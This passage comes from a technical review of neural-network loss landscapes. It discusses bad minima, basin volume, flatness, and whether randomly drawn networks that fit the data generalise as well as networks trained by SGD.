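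The success rates for wider students are also less certain than their two decimal places imply. For 18 units, the paper gives 57.50%, 59.29% and 64.18% in different places, a spread too large to be chance with 10,000 runs each. For 19 units, a second table gives 77.50% for plain gradient descent instead of 99.63%, but 99.48% when the output weights are also trained. Huang and colleagues don't explain the lower figure, which is more likely due to unfinished runs than to bad minima. Safran and Shamir continued their runs until the gradient had almost vanished and found no bad minima in 1,000 runs at this size. A failure rate of 22.5% would have produced about 225.

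The two groups' results differ more when the student has one extra unit than when the student and teacher have equal widths. With 17 teacher units and 18 student units, Safran and Shamir found that 20.9% of runs ended in bad minima, while Huang and colleagues found 36.88% in a separate count. Both groups agree that a second extra unit makes a large difference.

Two extra units may not be enough for much larger teachers. One extra unit helps less as the teacher grows. In Huang and colleagues' runs with one extra unit, the share that reached the global minimum fell from 99.74% for a teacher with 8 units to 44.24% for one with 19. With 20 teacher units, some students with two extra units still got stuck at high losses.

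The bad minima are fairly robust. When Huang and colleagues used randomly drawn teachers with 196, 392 or 784 inputs, whose weight vectors are only roughly perpendicular, the loss levels became less sharp but did not move. The results also apply to SGD if every step uses new examples and the steps become very small as the number of inputs grows. They don't cover the large steps that can carry a run past a narrow minimum. "Two extra units" is also hard to apply to a network that classifies photographs, because nobody knows how many units its teacher would have.

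### Bad minima that training never reaches

Training often ends in one of a few kinds of bad minimum in the ReLU problem, but in the spiked matrix-tensor model it can avoid all the bad minima even when there are exponentially many. The task in this model is to recover a hidden list of N numbers, called the signal, from noisy measurements of products of its entries, some of pairs and others of groups of p entries. The loss is the energy of a spherical spin glass plus two terms that fall as the current guess lines up with the signal. A minimum is bad if it has almost nothing in common with the signal.

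Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, calculated the average number of minima and compared it with the progress of gradient flow when N is very large. In one of their cases, with p = 3, the bad minima disappear when the signal-to-noise ratio of the pair measurements reaches 1.57. But gradient flow finds the signal once the ratio reaches about 1.35, where there are still exponentially many bad minima. It also slows considerably at ratios above 1.57, even though no bad minima remain. In this model, the presence of bad minima is a poor guide to whether training succeeds or how long it takes.

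*Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) explains how the flow avoids bad minima. From a random start, the flow heads for the highest and most numerous minima, as it does in a spin glass without a signal. The smallest Hessian eigenvalues at these minima are close to zero, so a small drop in curvature can turn them into saddles. The signal lowers the curvature in its own direction by an amount that depends on a number θ. This has no visible effect on the eigenvalues until θ exceeds 1, when one eigenvalue separates from the rest at the low end and its eigenvector points partly towards the signal. This is called the BBP transition, after the mathematicians Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Because the other eigenvalues reach down almost to zero at the minima where the flow would have stopped, the separated one is immediately negative. Those minima become saddles,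 and the flow moves away from them towards the signal.

For p = 3, with s as the signal-to-noise ratio and Δ as the noise variance of the triple products,

θ = s / √(s + 2/Δ)

In the case above, Δ is 4, so θ reaches 1 at s ≈ 1.37, close to the 1.35 found numerically. The formula comes from physicists' methods and still lacks a rigorous proof.

Deeper bad minima curve upward more strongly, so they remain minima after the higher ones have become saddles. The paper argues that high dimension makes them harmless, because the probability that a random start lies in one of their basins of attraction goes to zero as N grows, whereas in a few dimensions it would not. Here, high dimension keeps training away from bad minima even though they are numerous. Below the threshold, however, the flow gets stuck in the high minima no matter how large N is. High dimension also doesn't protect every model, since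 some runs of the ReLU student still ended in bad minima when the network had 784 inputs.

### Curvature at the starting point

The BBP transition can also occur at the start of training. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, studied students whose units square their input, with a finite amount of data. They calculated the Hessian at random starting weights and asked how many examples are needed before the direction of most negative curvature contains information about the teacher.

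Their loss divides each squared error by a + y, where y is the teacher's output and a is a small constant that keeps the ratio under control. Each example then adds curvature along its own input vector. For a given student unit, the amount is proportional to

(2λ²/p + ŷ − y) / (a + y)

Here p is now the number of student units, λ is the signal arriving at the unit, and ŷ is the student's output. With few units, λ and ŷ depend heavily on the random starting weights, which adds noise. As p grows, the first term vanishes and ŷ approaches 1, so the amount becomes (1 − y)/(a + y), which depends only on the teacher. Examples with y above 1 contribute downward curvature, and their inputs tend to line up with the teacher's weights, so the direction of steepest downward curvature begins to point towards those weights.

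For a very wide student and a teacher with p* units, the transition happens at p*(a + 1)/2 examples per input. With one teacher unit, 1,000 inputs and a close to zero, that is about 500 examples, the minimum any method needs to learn anything about the teacher. Narrower students generally need more examples. Adding a unit sometimes raises the requirement slightly, but Annesi and colleagues expect these exceptions to disappear in networks with a realistic number of inputs.

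A wider student therefore starts with better information about which direction to move in. Annesi and colleagues did not follow the training itself, so it is less clear whether training uses that information. They also leave open how extra units affect the later transition, at which the high minima turn into saddles.

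## Do solutions that fail on new data take up less room in high dimensions?

The loss cannot go any lower at a bad global minimum, so downhill escape routes cannot explain why training avoids it. According to the explanation based on dimension, settings that do well on new data lie in wider basins, and a slightly wider basin has enormously more volume in high dimensions.

### Five percent wider

If one basin is r times as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is r^N times as large. The table gives this ratio when the basin is 5% wider (r = 1.05).

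| Dimensions | How many times larger the volume is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 |
| 100 | about 130 |
| 10,000 | about 10^212 |
| 269,722 | about 10^5,700 |

The last row is the size of a small image classifier. For that network, about 9% more width gives a ratio of 10^10,000.

This calculation doesn't show which basins are wider. If bad solutions had the wider basins, high dimension would multiply their advantage just as much. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that good solutions have wider basins, and preferably an explanation. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) objected that the volume argument doesn't explain why solutions differ so much in flatness or basin volume.

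The difference in width between real basins also varies by direction, and a few very flat directions affect volume much less than small differences across many others. Suppose one basin is twice as wide as another in 1,000 directions and 1% narrower in the other 268,722. The wider directions multiply its volume by about 10^301 and the narrower ones divide it by about 10^1,173, so the basin with the flatter directions is smaller by a factor of about 10^872.

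### Basins of attraction

An early version of the argument came from Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. They asked why training almost never reaches solutions that do no better than guessing on new data, and first looked at the training method. Replacing SGD with gradient descent on the full data set lowered test accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.5 percentage points. They also drew the starting weights in four different ways. A small network averaged about 99% on MNIST every time, and a larger one averaged between 79% and 85% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the landscape was responsible, because the basins of attraction of good minima fill almost the whole space:

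Vol(B_bad) / Vol(B_good) ≈ 0

This step is nearly circular. A minimum's basin of attraction is by definition the set of starting points that lead to it, so saying that random starts nearly always fall in good basins only repeats the observation. Independent evidence has to come from some other property of the minima, and Wu and colleagues used curvature.

Ordinary training doesn't produce the bad solutions they needed to measure, so they trained a network with 3,781 parameters on 512 correctly labelled MNIST digits together with an "attack set" of other digits with wrong labels. This network fitted the 512 digits perfectly but did badly on new ones. Its largest Hessian eigenvalues were much larger than those of a normally trained network, so its basin was steeper. A network with about half a million parameters, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, showed the same trend.

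Wu and colleagues called their curvature measure a rough estimate of volume, and it could not distinguish between solutions with similar test accuracy. It also describes only the immediate surroundings of a minimum. A narrow slot at the bottom of a wide funnel has high curvature but a large basin of attraction, so high curvature at a minimum doesn't prove that few starting points lead there.

For networks with one hidden layer, they also proved a bound that links the curvature of the loss to the complexity of the function, which they measured by how steeply the output changes with the input. If the weights are small and the fit is good, a complex function must lie where the curvature is high. This helps explain why some bad solutions are narrow, but the bound doesn't show whether simple functions lie where the curvature is low.

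### Poisoned networks

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, turned the idea into a measurement of volume. (This is a different Huang from the one in the teacher-student experiments.) They made bad global minima by "poisoning" the loss. Write p for the probability that the network gives to the correct label of an image. The poisoned loss is

L = −(1 − β) · mean of log p over the training set − β · mean of log(1 − p) over the poison set

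The first term is the usual loss. The second term is small when the network assigns low probability to the correct labels of the poison images, so minimizing it trains the network to give wrong answers on images of the same kind as the training images. β sets the balance between the two terms. With enough parameters, gradient descent can bring both close to zero.

They applied this to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and used its 531,000 extra images as poison. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, once normally and once with poison, from the same starting weights. Both networks classified every training image correctly. On test images, the normal network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%.

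To measure a basin, Huang and colleagues started at the minimum and moved in a random direction until the loss rose above 0.1. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. In n dimensions the volume is

V = ω_n E[rⁿ]

where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and E is the average over all directions, which they estimated from 3,000 random ones. On SVHN, the good basins came out at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones. Their CIFAR-10 network, also a ResNet-18, had 269,722 parameters. If the SVHN network was the same size, a 9% difference in radius would be enough to produce this gap, which fits their remark that the basins do not look dramatically different in plots.

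Plots of a simpler problem, separating two classes of points arranged in a spiral called a swiss roll, suggest why poisoned basins are narrower. The normal network's boundary lay well away from the training points, while the poisoned network's boundary left many of them in small pockets or at the tips of narrow strips surrounded by the other class. A slight change to the weights moves the boundary and puts points close to it on the wrong side.

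Bad minima were also easy to find. Huang and colleagues saved the weights at every tenth epoch of a normal run on the swiss roll, then restarted from each with the poisoned loss. Every restart led to a nearby solution that fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. The normal run ended at 98.5%. Some bad minima therefore lie near the path that normal training takes, though how near is less clear, because the published map projects the parameter space into two dimensions by a method that distorts distances.

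Another experiment made the good solution narrow instead. The network had to separate rings of red and blue points, and when the gap between the rings was wide, it consistently found a circular boundary. The researchers then narrowed the gap, so that any separating circle had to pass very close to points on both sides. Two networks trained from different random seeds now learned irregular boundaries that enclosed red points piecemeal and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. This is more direct evidence that width matters, because the experiment changed the good solution itself and training then missed it. But a boundary that switches within a narrow gap also requires larger weights, which take longer to learn, so width may not be the only cause.

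Huang and colleagues summed up their explanation as "high dimensionality crushes bad minima into dust". They asked how volume should be defined but did not claim to have the answer.

### The widest direction decides the estimate

The volume formula raises each radius to the power n, so with 269,722 parameters, a direction with a 1% larger radius counts about 10^1,166 times as much. The average over 3,000 directions is in effect the largest value divided by 3,000, and one direction with an unusually large radius can make a small basin look large.

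*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) showed that estimates of a basin's volume from random directions are usually far too low, typically by "millions of orders of magnitude". Suppose, for example, that a basin is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with a radius of 1 and half with a radius of 100. Its volume is that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But a typical random direction points partly along all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge to about 1.4. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of roughly 10^850. Correcting it would require directions so rare that no feasible sample contains them.

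By a standard inequality, the chance that the method overestimates a basin's volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so each estimate can serve as a lower bound. But lower bounds on two volumes do not bound their ratio. If the radii vary more in bad basins than in good ones, the method will underestimate the bad ones by more, and part of the measured gap in volume will come from the method.

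Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Adam, a common training method, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, which roughly indicates which directions are flat. This method raised the estimates by several standard deviations in a language model with 31 million parameters. Large overestimates are so unlikely that a higher estimate is almost certainly better. Oddly, using the full Hessian to choose the directions helped very little in a small network, although using only its diagonal helped a lot.

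### Measuring along straight lines

The formula counts only settings that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the low-loss region. Low-loss regions are often curved, as the paths between trained networks show, so a straight line soon leaves them.

Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, sampled the area around minima in a way that can follow such curves. They moved a trained network away from its minimum in random directions, using several fixed step sizes, then retrained it after each move and recorded its path. They did this for 108 image classifiers with test accuracies between about 85% and 95%. Perturbed networks returned almost directly to the better minima, but often wandered outward first around the worse ones.

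The researchers then tested how well the recorded losses and accuracies predict test performance. They sorted the networks into five groups by test loss and trained simple classifiers to predict each network's group. The classifiers were right 31.8% of the time using data from straight lines and 39.2% using data from the retraining routes, compared with 20% for guessing. The curved retraining routes therefore capture information that straight lines miss, but neither method predicts performance well.

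*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a measure called local entropy, which averages over directions at one fixed distance from the trained network and gives more weight to directions where the loss is low. This avoids raising a radius to a huge power, but the result depends on the chosen distance.

### The same function, fifty times sharper

A deeper objection concerns what width means. A ReLU unit satisfies

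ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z)

for every positive α. Multiplying all the weights into a layer of such units by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this to show that every minimum with some curvature has an equivalent that is as sharp as one likes.

In the two-weight chain, for example, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, so they do equally well on new data. But the largest curvature of the loss (ab − 1)² is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), which makes the second setting about fifty times sharper.

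Volume also can't be used to compare minima if it means the size of the connected region where the loss stays within some threshold of the minimum. Around the curve ab = 1, the band of low loss gets thinner in proportion to 1/a as a increases. The area under 1/a grows without limit, so the band has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks in general, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers has infinite volume under this definition.

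The straight-line volume is often finite, but rescaling can change it too. In a network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, the first layer has 200,704 weights and the second has 2,560. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 1.05 and dividing the second layer's by 1.05 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it stretches the basin in 200,704 directions and shrinks it in 2,560. The basin's volume grows by about 4,200 orders of magnitude, a large part of the gap that Huang and colleagues reported.

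Researchers can guard against this by measuring distances relative to the size of the weights. Huang and colleagues rescaled each filter (a group of weights feeding one unit) to unit length before comparing sharpness. But Dinh and colleagues also pointed out that any smooth change of coordinates reshapes the landscape, and rescaling filters accounts for only one kind of change. Some measurements of width can still be meaningful, because changing the coordinates also changes the route that gradient descent takes. Width in the coordinates used for training could therefore still affect where training ends.

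Wu and colleagues replied that ordinary training starts and ends with small weights, so extreme rescalings do not arise in practice. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) added that rescaling two layers cannot make every sharp minimum flat, since it leaves the ratio of curvatures within a layer unchanged. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), researchers rescaled a network during training. Its sharpness jumped, then quickly fell as SGD continued, which suggests that training does not stay in such artificially sharp places. These replies support comparing the flatness of networks trained in similar ways, but they do not show that flatness determines how well a network does on new data.

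### Volume as a probability

Scherlis and Belrose avoided infinite volumes by weighting parameter space by the distribution of starting weights, which makes a region's volume a probability. They also defined the region by requiring the network's output probabilities to stay close to those of the original network, instead of requiring a low loss. The volume therefore measures how precisely the weights must be set to get that behaviour.

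Scherlis and Belrose estimated that, for the language model Pythia 31M, the probability of drawing such a near-copy at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 zeros per parameter. They said it was unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

They then compared a normal and a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned one had the smaller volume at the end of training, with or without the improved sampling. Its volume was larger earlier in training but fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on validation images and the loss on poison images also diverged strongly. Huang and colleagues' finding therefore holds with a better estimator and a definition of volume that is always finite.

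A larger volume still doesn't guarantee that training is more likely to end there. Scherlis and Belrose wrote the relation between the two as a sum. If A and B are two regions of low training loss, then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

P is the probability that training ends in a region. The density ratio compares how much training raises the chance of ending in A, relative to a random draw, with how much it raises the chance of ending in B. The restricted form of the volume hypothesis is that the first term on the right is larger than the second. None of these experiments measured the second term, which includes implicit bias, so even a reliable gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume would not show whether the hypothesis is true.

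### Many small basins

Comparing single basins also leaves out how many basins of each kind there are, and there are far more ways to label a test set badly than well. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images in ten classes. There are about 10^2,200 ways to label them with 97.1% accuracy and about 10^24,600 ways with 28.2% accuracy. If each labelling had its own basin, the bad basins would outnumber the good ones by about 22,400 orders of magnitude, more than enough to make up for each bad basin being 10,000 orders of magnitude smaller. This assumption overstates the number of separate basins, because one basin can contain networks that label the test images differently, and the network may be unable to produce some of the labellings. Huang and colleagues also gave 10,000 only as a minimum. Still, their figure alone does not show that bad solutions take up less room in total.

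In some simple models, narrow solutions do outnumber wide ones. The binary perceptron is a single unit whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is a count of solutions. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) reports that solutions that classify the examples with a wide margin are exponentially rarer than solutions with no margin. The typical no-margin solution is isolated, while the wide-margin ones lie in the middle of dense regions of other solutions. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), a review, also describes typical solutions with no others close by, alongside rare clusters.

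Yet *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that the solutions training algorithms find in this model tend not to be isolated. Training therefore tends to find a rare kind of solution here, one surrounded by many others, rather than the kind that takes up the most room in total. The same paper reports that in networks with one or two layers and continuous weights, rare and very wide minima also coexist with far more numerous narrow ones.

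The phrase "volume hypothesis" can refer to the size of one basin or to the total volume of all the networks that fit the data and do well on new data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use the second definition, which researchers can test by drawing networks at random. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated such totals for a small problem. On that problem, the average network at a given training loss, weighted by volume, did better on new data than trained networks did.

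### When the better solution is the smaller one

Unlike normal networks, poisoned networks do badly on new data and have learned from extra examples. Either difference could make their basins smaller. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, separated the two by adding extra examples with correct labels.

Fan and colleagues trained one network on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, which include those 60. Both fit the 60 digits, so both are solutions in the loss landscape that those digits define. The first scores 67.5% on new digits and the second 97.7%. They measured both basins using only the loss on the 60 digits, along 500 random directions scaled to the size of the weights, and found that the network with the lower score had the larger basin.

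This is unlikely to come from one unusual direction, because the average and smallest radii generally gave the same ranking as the largest. The ranking also stayed the same with a different loss threshold, with SGD instead of a variant of Adam, and with a convolutional network. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the solution that training found with a given amount of data consistently took up more room than the better solutions it found with more data.

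The results undermine the claim that a large volume means good performance on new data. Training did tend to end in the larger basins, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But with 60 digits the largest basin belonged to a mediocre network, and high dimension multiplied the difference in volume between that basin and the basin of a much better network. The volume argument can therefore explain why training doesn't find terrible solutions, and also why training on little data doesn't find excellent ones.

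As examples are added, nearly every basin shrinks. The basins of networks that have not learned from the new examples shrink fastest and then disappear, so the largest remaining basin belongs to a solution that was relatively small before. Fan and colleagues found that the largest radius of the solution that training reaches falls as a power of the number of examples. The last column shows what their fitted powers imply for a thousandfold increase in data.

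| Data and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data | Largest radius after 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 28% of the original |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 20% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so a fall to 28% shrinks the estimated volume by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude. Test accuracy rises by 30 percentage points over the same change. In orders of magnitude, the drop in volume is more than ten times the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues reported between good and poisoned networks, and it goes in the opposite direction. However, the two figures come from different networks, and the larger one compares basins in different landscapes.

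Wrong labels still have an effect beyond that of adding more data. When Fan and colleagues repeated the poisoning experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the basins much more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Adding about 3% poisoned data usually made a visible difference, though a few CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoned data were exceptions. Fan and colleagues suggest that most small basins belong to bad solutions and a few belong to very good ones.

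The width of a minimum still modestly predicts performance on new data when the data set is fixed and only the training method varies. Smaller batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy, and so did sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for settings where the loss stays low nearby. However, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that techniques for reducing overfitting often led large networks to sharper minima, sometimes with better results on new data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructed convex problems, which have no bad local minima, where flat solutions fail on new data and sharp ones perform perfectly.

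Training also did not always find the largest basin. On the swiss roll and on arithmetic modulo 97, with enough data, Fan and colleagues sometimes found a solution with a smaller basin than solutions from larger data sets had. They suggest that many small basins of the same kind may together take up more room than a few large ones. But the differences were no larger than the variation between random seeds, so these cases are weak evidence either way.

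The arithmetic task also shows grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after much longer training. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed while test accuracy rose dramatically and the basin steadily shrank, so the solution that did well on new data took up less room than the earlier one that did poorly. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became easier to compress during grokking, so the final solution may be simple even though its basin is narrow.

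## Do randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

Scherlis and Belrose's sum has one term for volume and one for the bias of the training method. Guess and Check removes the training term. It draws every parameter at random, and redraws them all until the network fits every training example. No draw depends on a gradient or on the previous draw, so each kind of solution appears in proportion to its total volume, however many basins that volume is spread over.

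If the chance of training ending at a solution depends only on the volume that solution occupies in parameter space, randomly drawn networks that fit the training data should do as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. If the trained networks do better, training must reach good solutions more often than expected from their volume alone.

### The price of guessing

If a random draw fits the data with probability p, Guess and Check takes 1/p tries on average. For labelling n two-class examples by coin flip, p is 2^−n, so 16 examples take about 65,000 tries and 32 take 4.3 billion. With ten classes, guessing the labels of 30 examples takes 10^30 tries.

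Let p(n) be the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the first n examples. How fast p(n) falls as n grows depends on how well random networks generalise. Of the networks that fit the first n examples, a fraction p(n + 1)/p(n) also get the next one right. Averaged over possible next examples, this fraction is the test accuracy of Guess and Check. One more example doubles the expected number of tries at 50% accuracy, the same as flipping a coin, and increases it by a quarter at 80%. Even at a constant 80%, the number of tries grows exponentially, and fitting 1,000 examples would take about 10^97 tries.

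Pakman and colleagues describe the same link in terms of learning theory. A procedure that stops after about 1/p guesses has in effect chosen from a list of 1/p functions, and the number of examples needed to choose reliably from a list grows only with the logarithm of its length. So if random networks compute the right function fairly often, Guess and Check is quick and accurate.

Researchers have drawn networks at random until one fit the data, but with a few dozen examples at most. For larger data sets, they have to estimate what this search would find.

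### A million trained networks

The comparison with the most images is also one of the oldest. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) asked whether random and trained networks compute the same functions, which is a stricter test than comparing their accuracy. The main task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones after training on 10,000 images. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. For each function f, the researchers compared two probabilities:

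- P_SGD(f) is the probability that SGD, stopped as soon as the network fits all 10,000 images, ends at f.
- P_B(f) is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f, given that it fits all 10,000 images. The B stands for Bayesian, since Bayes' rule gives this probability if the distribution of random weights is the prior.

They estimated P_SGD by training a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and counting how often each function appeared. Estimating P_B by drawing networks at random was infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly normal. A random network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, which let them estimate P_B with a formula.

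The two methods agreed closely. The average test error was 1.61% for the random fits and 1.88% for SGD. Both methods produced the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

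More than half of the 10^30 labellings get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. For random fits to average fewer than two errors, a good labelling must typically have so much more volume than a bad one that the difference outweighs the enormous number of bad ones. The poisoned-network experiments had left open whether differences in volume could be that large.

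The correlation also held for several variants of SGD, for pictures of clothing and for a network that classified film reviews. On a small ionosphere dataset with 301 training examples, randomly drawn networks that fit the data did slightly worse than networks trained with Adam (5.41% error against 4.59%). Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD contributes to the preference for good solutions but is not its main source.

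However, this comparison used a Gaussian process instead of actually drawing random networks. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones may behave differently. The main experiment also treated the labels as target values of −1 and 1, which favoured functions whose outputs on the training images were close to those targets. Guess and Check accepts any output with the right sign, however close to zero, so the Gaussian process may have left out many barely adequate fits that real guessing would find.

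### Guess and Check on up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and ran Guess and Check itself. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 given between 2 and 32 training images. The network could fit every training image and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so bad global minima did exist. Yet the random networks that fit the training images scored about as well on test images as those trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

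This result depends on how Chiang and colleagues matched the networks. Once a ReLU network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any answer. They therefore normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss, and compared random and trained networks only if their normalised losses fell in the same bin. In slides on the work, they acknowledged that without the bins SGD would do "much much better", because most of the random fits had higher losses.

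That concession matters because the volume hypothesis is about the solutions that a random draw usually finds, which have high normalised loss. If SGD regularly reaches lower losses that random draws seldom reach, comparing networks within the same loss bin leaves out part of what training contributes.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, and a greedy search tries random settings near the best network found so far. Both did about as well as SGD, so good performance does not require gradients. But both improve a network step by step, as SGD does, and the researchers noted that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

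### Large starting weights had held SGD back

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced the earlier match to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets by each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average accuracy on new images of these digits was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the more usual Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3% while Guess and Check hardly changed.

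Large weights produce large outputs, which almost stop training once the answers are right. The loss on one example is

log(1 + e^−m)

where m is the output for the correct class minus the output for the other class. At m = 20, the slope of this loss is about 2 × 10^−9. SGD therefore stays close to the first fit it finds, even if the boundary between the classes passes very near some training images. With smaller starting weights, m is still small when the answers become right, and SGD goes on pushing the boundary away from the images. Guess and Check checks only which output is larger, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect it.

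Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already fit all 16 images, so any further improvement would come from SGD, not from volume. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as accurate as those trained from ordinary starting weights. This is hard to reconcile with the volume hypothesis, at least for 16 images, because SGD moved from typical fits to better ones, which must take up only a small part of the space of fits.

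Matching networks by loss does not support the earlier conclusion either. After one epoch of training from good starting weights, SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of random networks. Within the same loss bins, the SGD networks still generalised better on average.

The two groups also disagree about width. Chiang and colleagues found that, at a given normalised loss, wider random networks did better on new data, and they concluded that widening a network enlarges the volume of good minima. Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to the normalisation, which divides the output by the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a layer of k units that passes every signal on unchanged has a norm of √k. The normalisation therefore divides by 10 for a layer of 100 such units and by 20 for a layer of 400, although neither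 layer changes its input.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, which relates the loss to the distance between an image and the boundary. Measured this way, wider random networks did worse at a given loss. Since the answer depends on the normalisation, they based their main conclusions on plain average accuracy:

| Change to the network | Accuracy with SGD | Accuracy with Guess and Check | Probability that a random draw fits |
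|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Rises | About the same | About the same |
| Deeper | Falls or stays the same | Falls | Falls |

These averages cover three kinds of network, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with enough data. The row on width matters most for the dimensional explanation. Widening these networks added many dimensions, but it helped only the trained ones and did not make good solutions a larger share of the solutions that fit the training data.

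Better solutions existed even for the narrowest network. After training on 400 images, it did well on new images, and the same weights also fit the smaller training sets. SGD didn't find such weights when it had only a few images to learn from.

### Random fits that beat trained ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by estimating volumes. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Here it is the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training loss and a given test accuracy or test loss. They simulated the parameters as the positions of moving particles, with each parameter confined to a fixed range to keep the volumes finite. The simulation added a penalty to combinations of losses and accuracies it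 had already visited, and they estimated the volumes from the penalties needed to even out the visits.

On four tasks, the states with the most volume at a low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD or similar methods. On a small set of MNIST digits, for example, they scored about 76%, compared with 68% for the SGD networks. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

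Peleg and Hein found that the test accuracy of typical fits fell with depth, but *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, an earlier study of a small network that separated two spirals, had found that it rose. Neither result is likely to hold for every network and data set.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* later applied the idea to grokking. It argues that gradient-based methods "cool" the parameters too fast on tasks that show grokking, so the network gets trapped, like a glass, in minima that fail on new data. On this account, a trained network generalises worse than a randomly drawn one that fits the data until training has run for a long time. Fan and colleagues had found that the basin around the network shrinks during grokking, but this need not conflict with the entropy results, which add up the volume of all the basins.

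*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. All of them had learned modular arithmetic. They then had to memorise noisy new data before being tested on the original task. The sampled networks kept an accuracy of about 95%, but the trained ones dropped to about 75%. Typical solutions may therefore be more robust than trained ones even when both pass the same test, although this evidence comes from a single kind of task.

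### A walk that counts networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, and Yang and colleagues, according to Pakman's group, had used much more data. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite and volume can be measured by counting them. Their base network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings, or about 10^22,866. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

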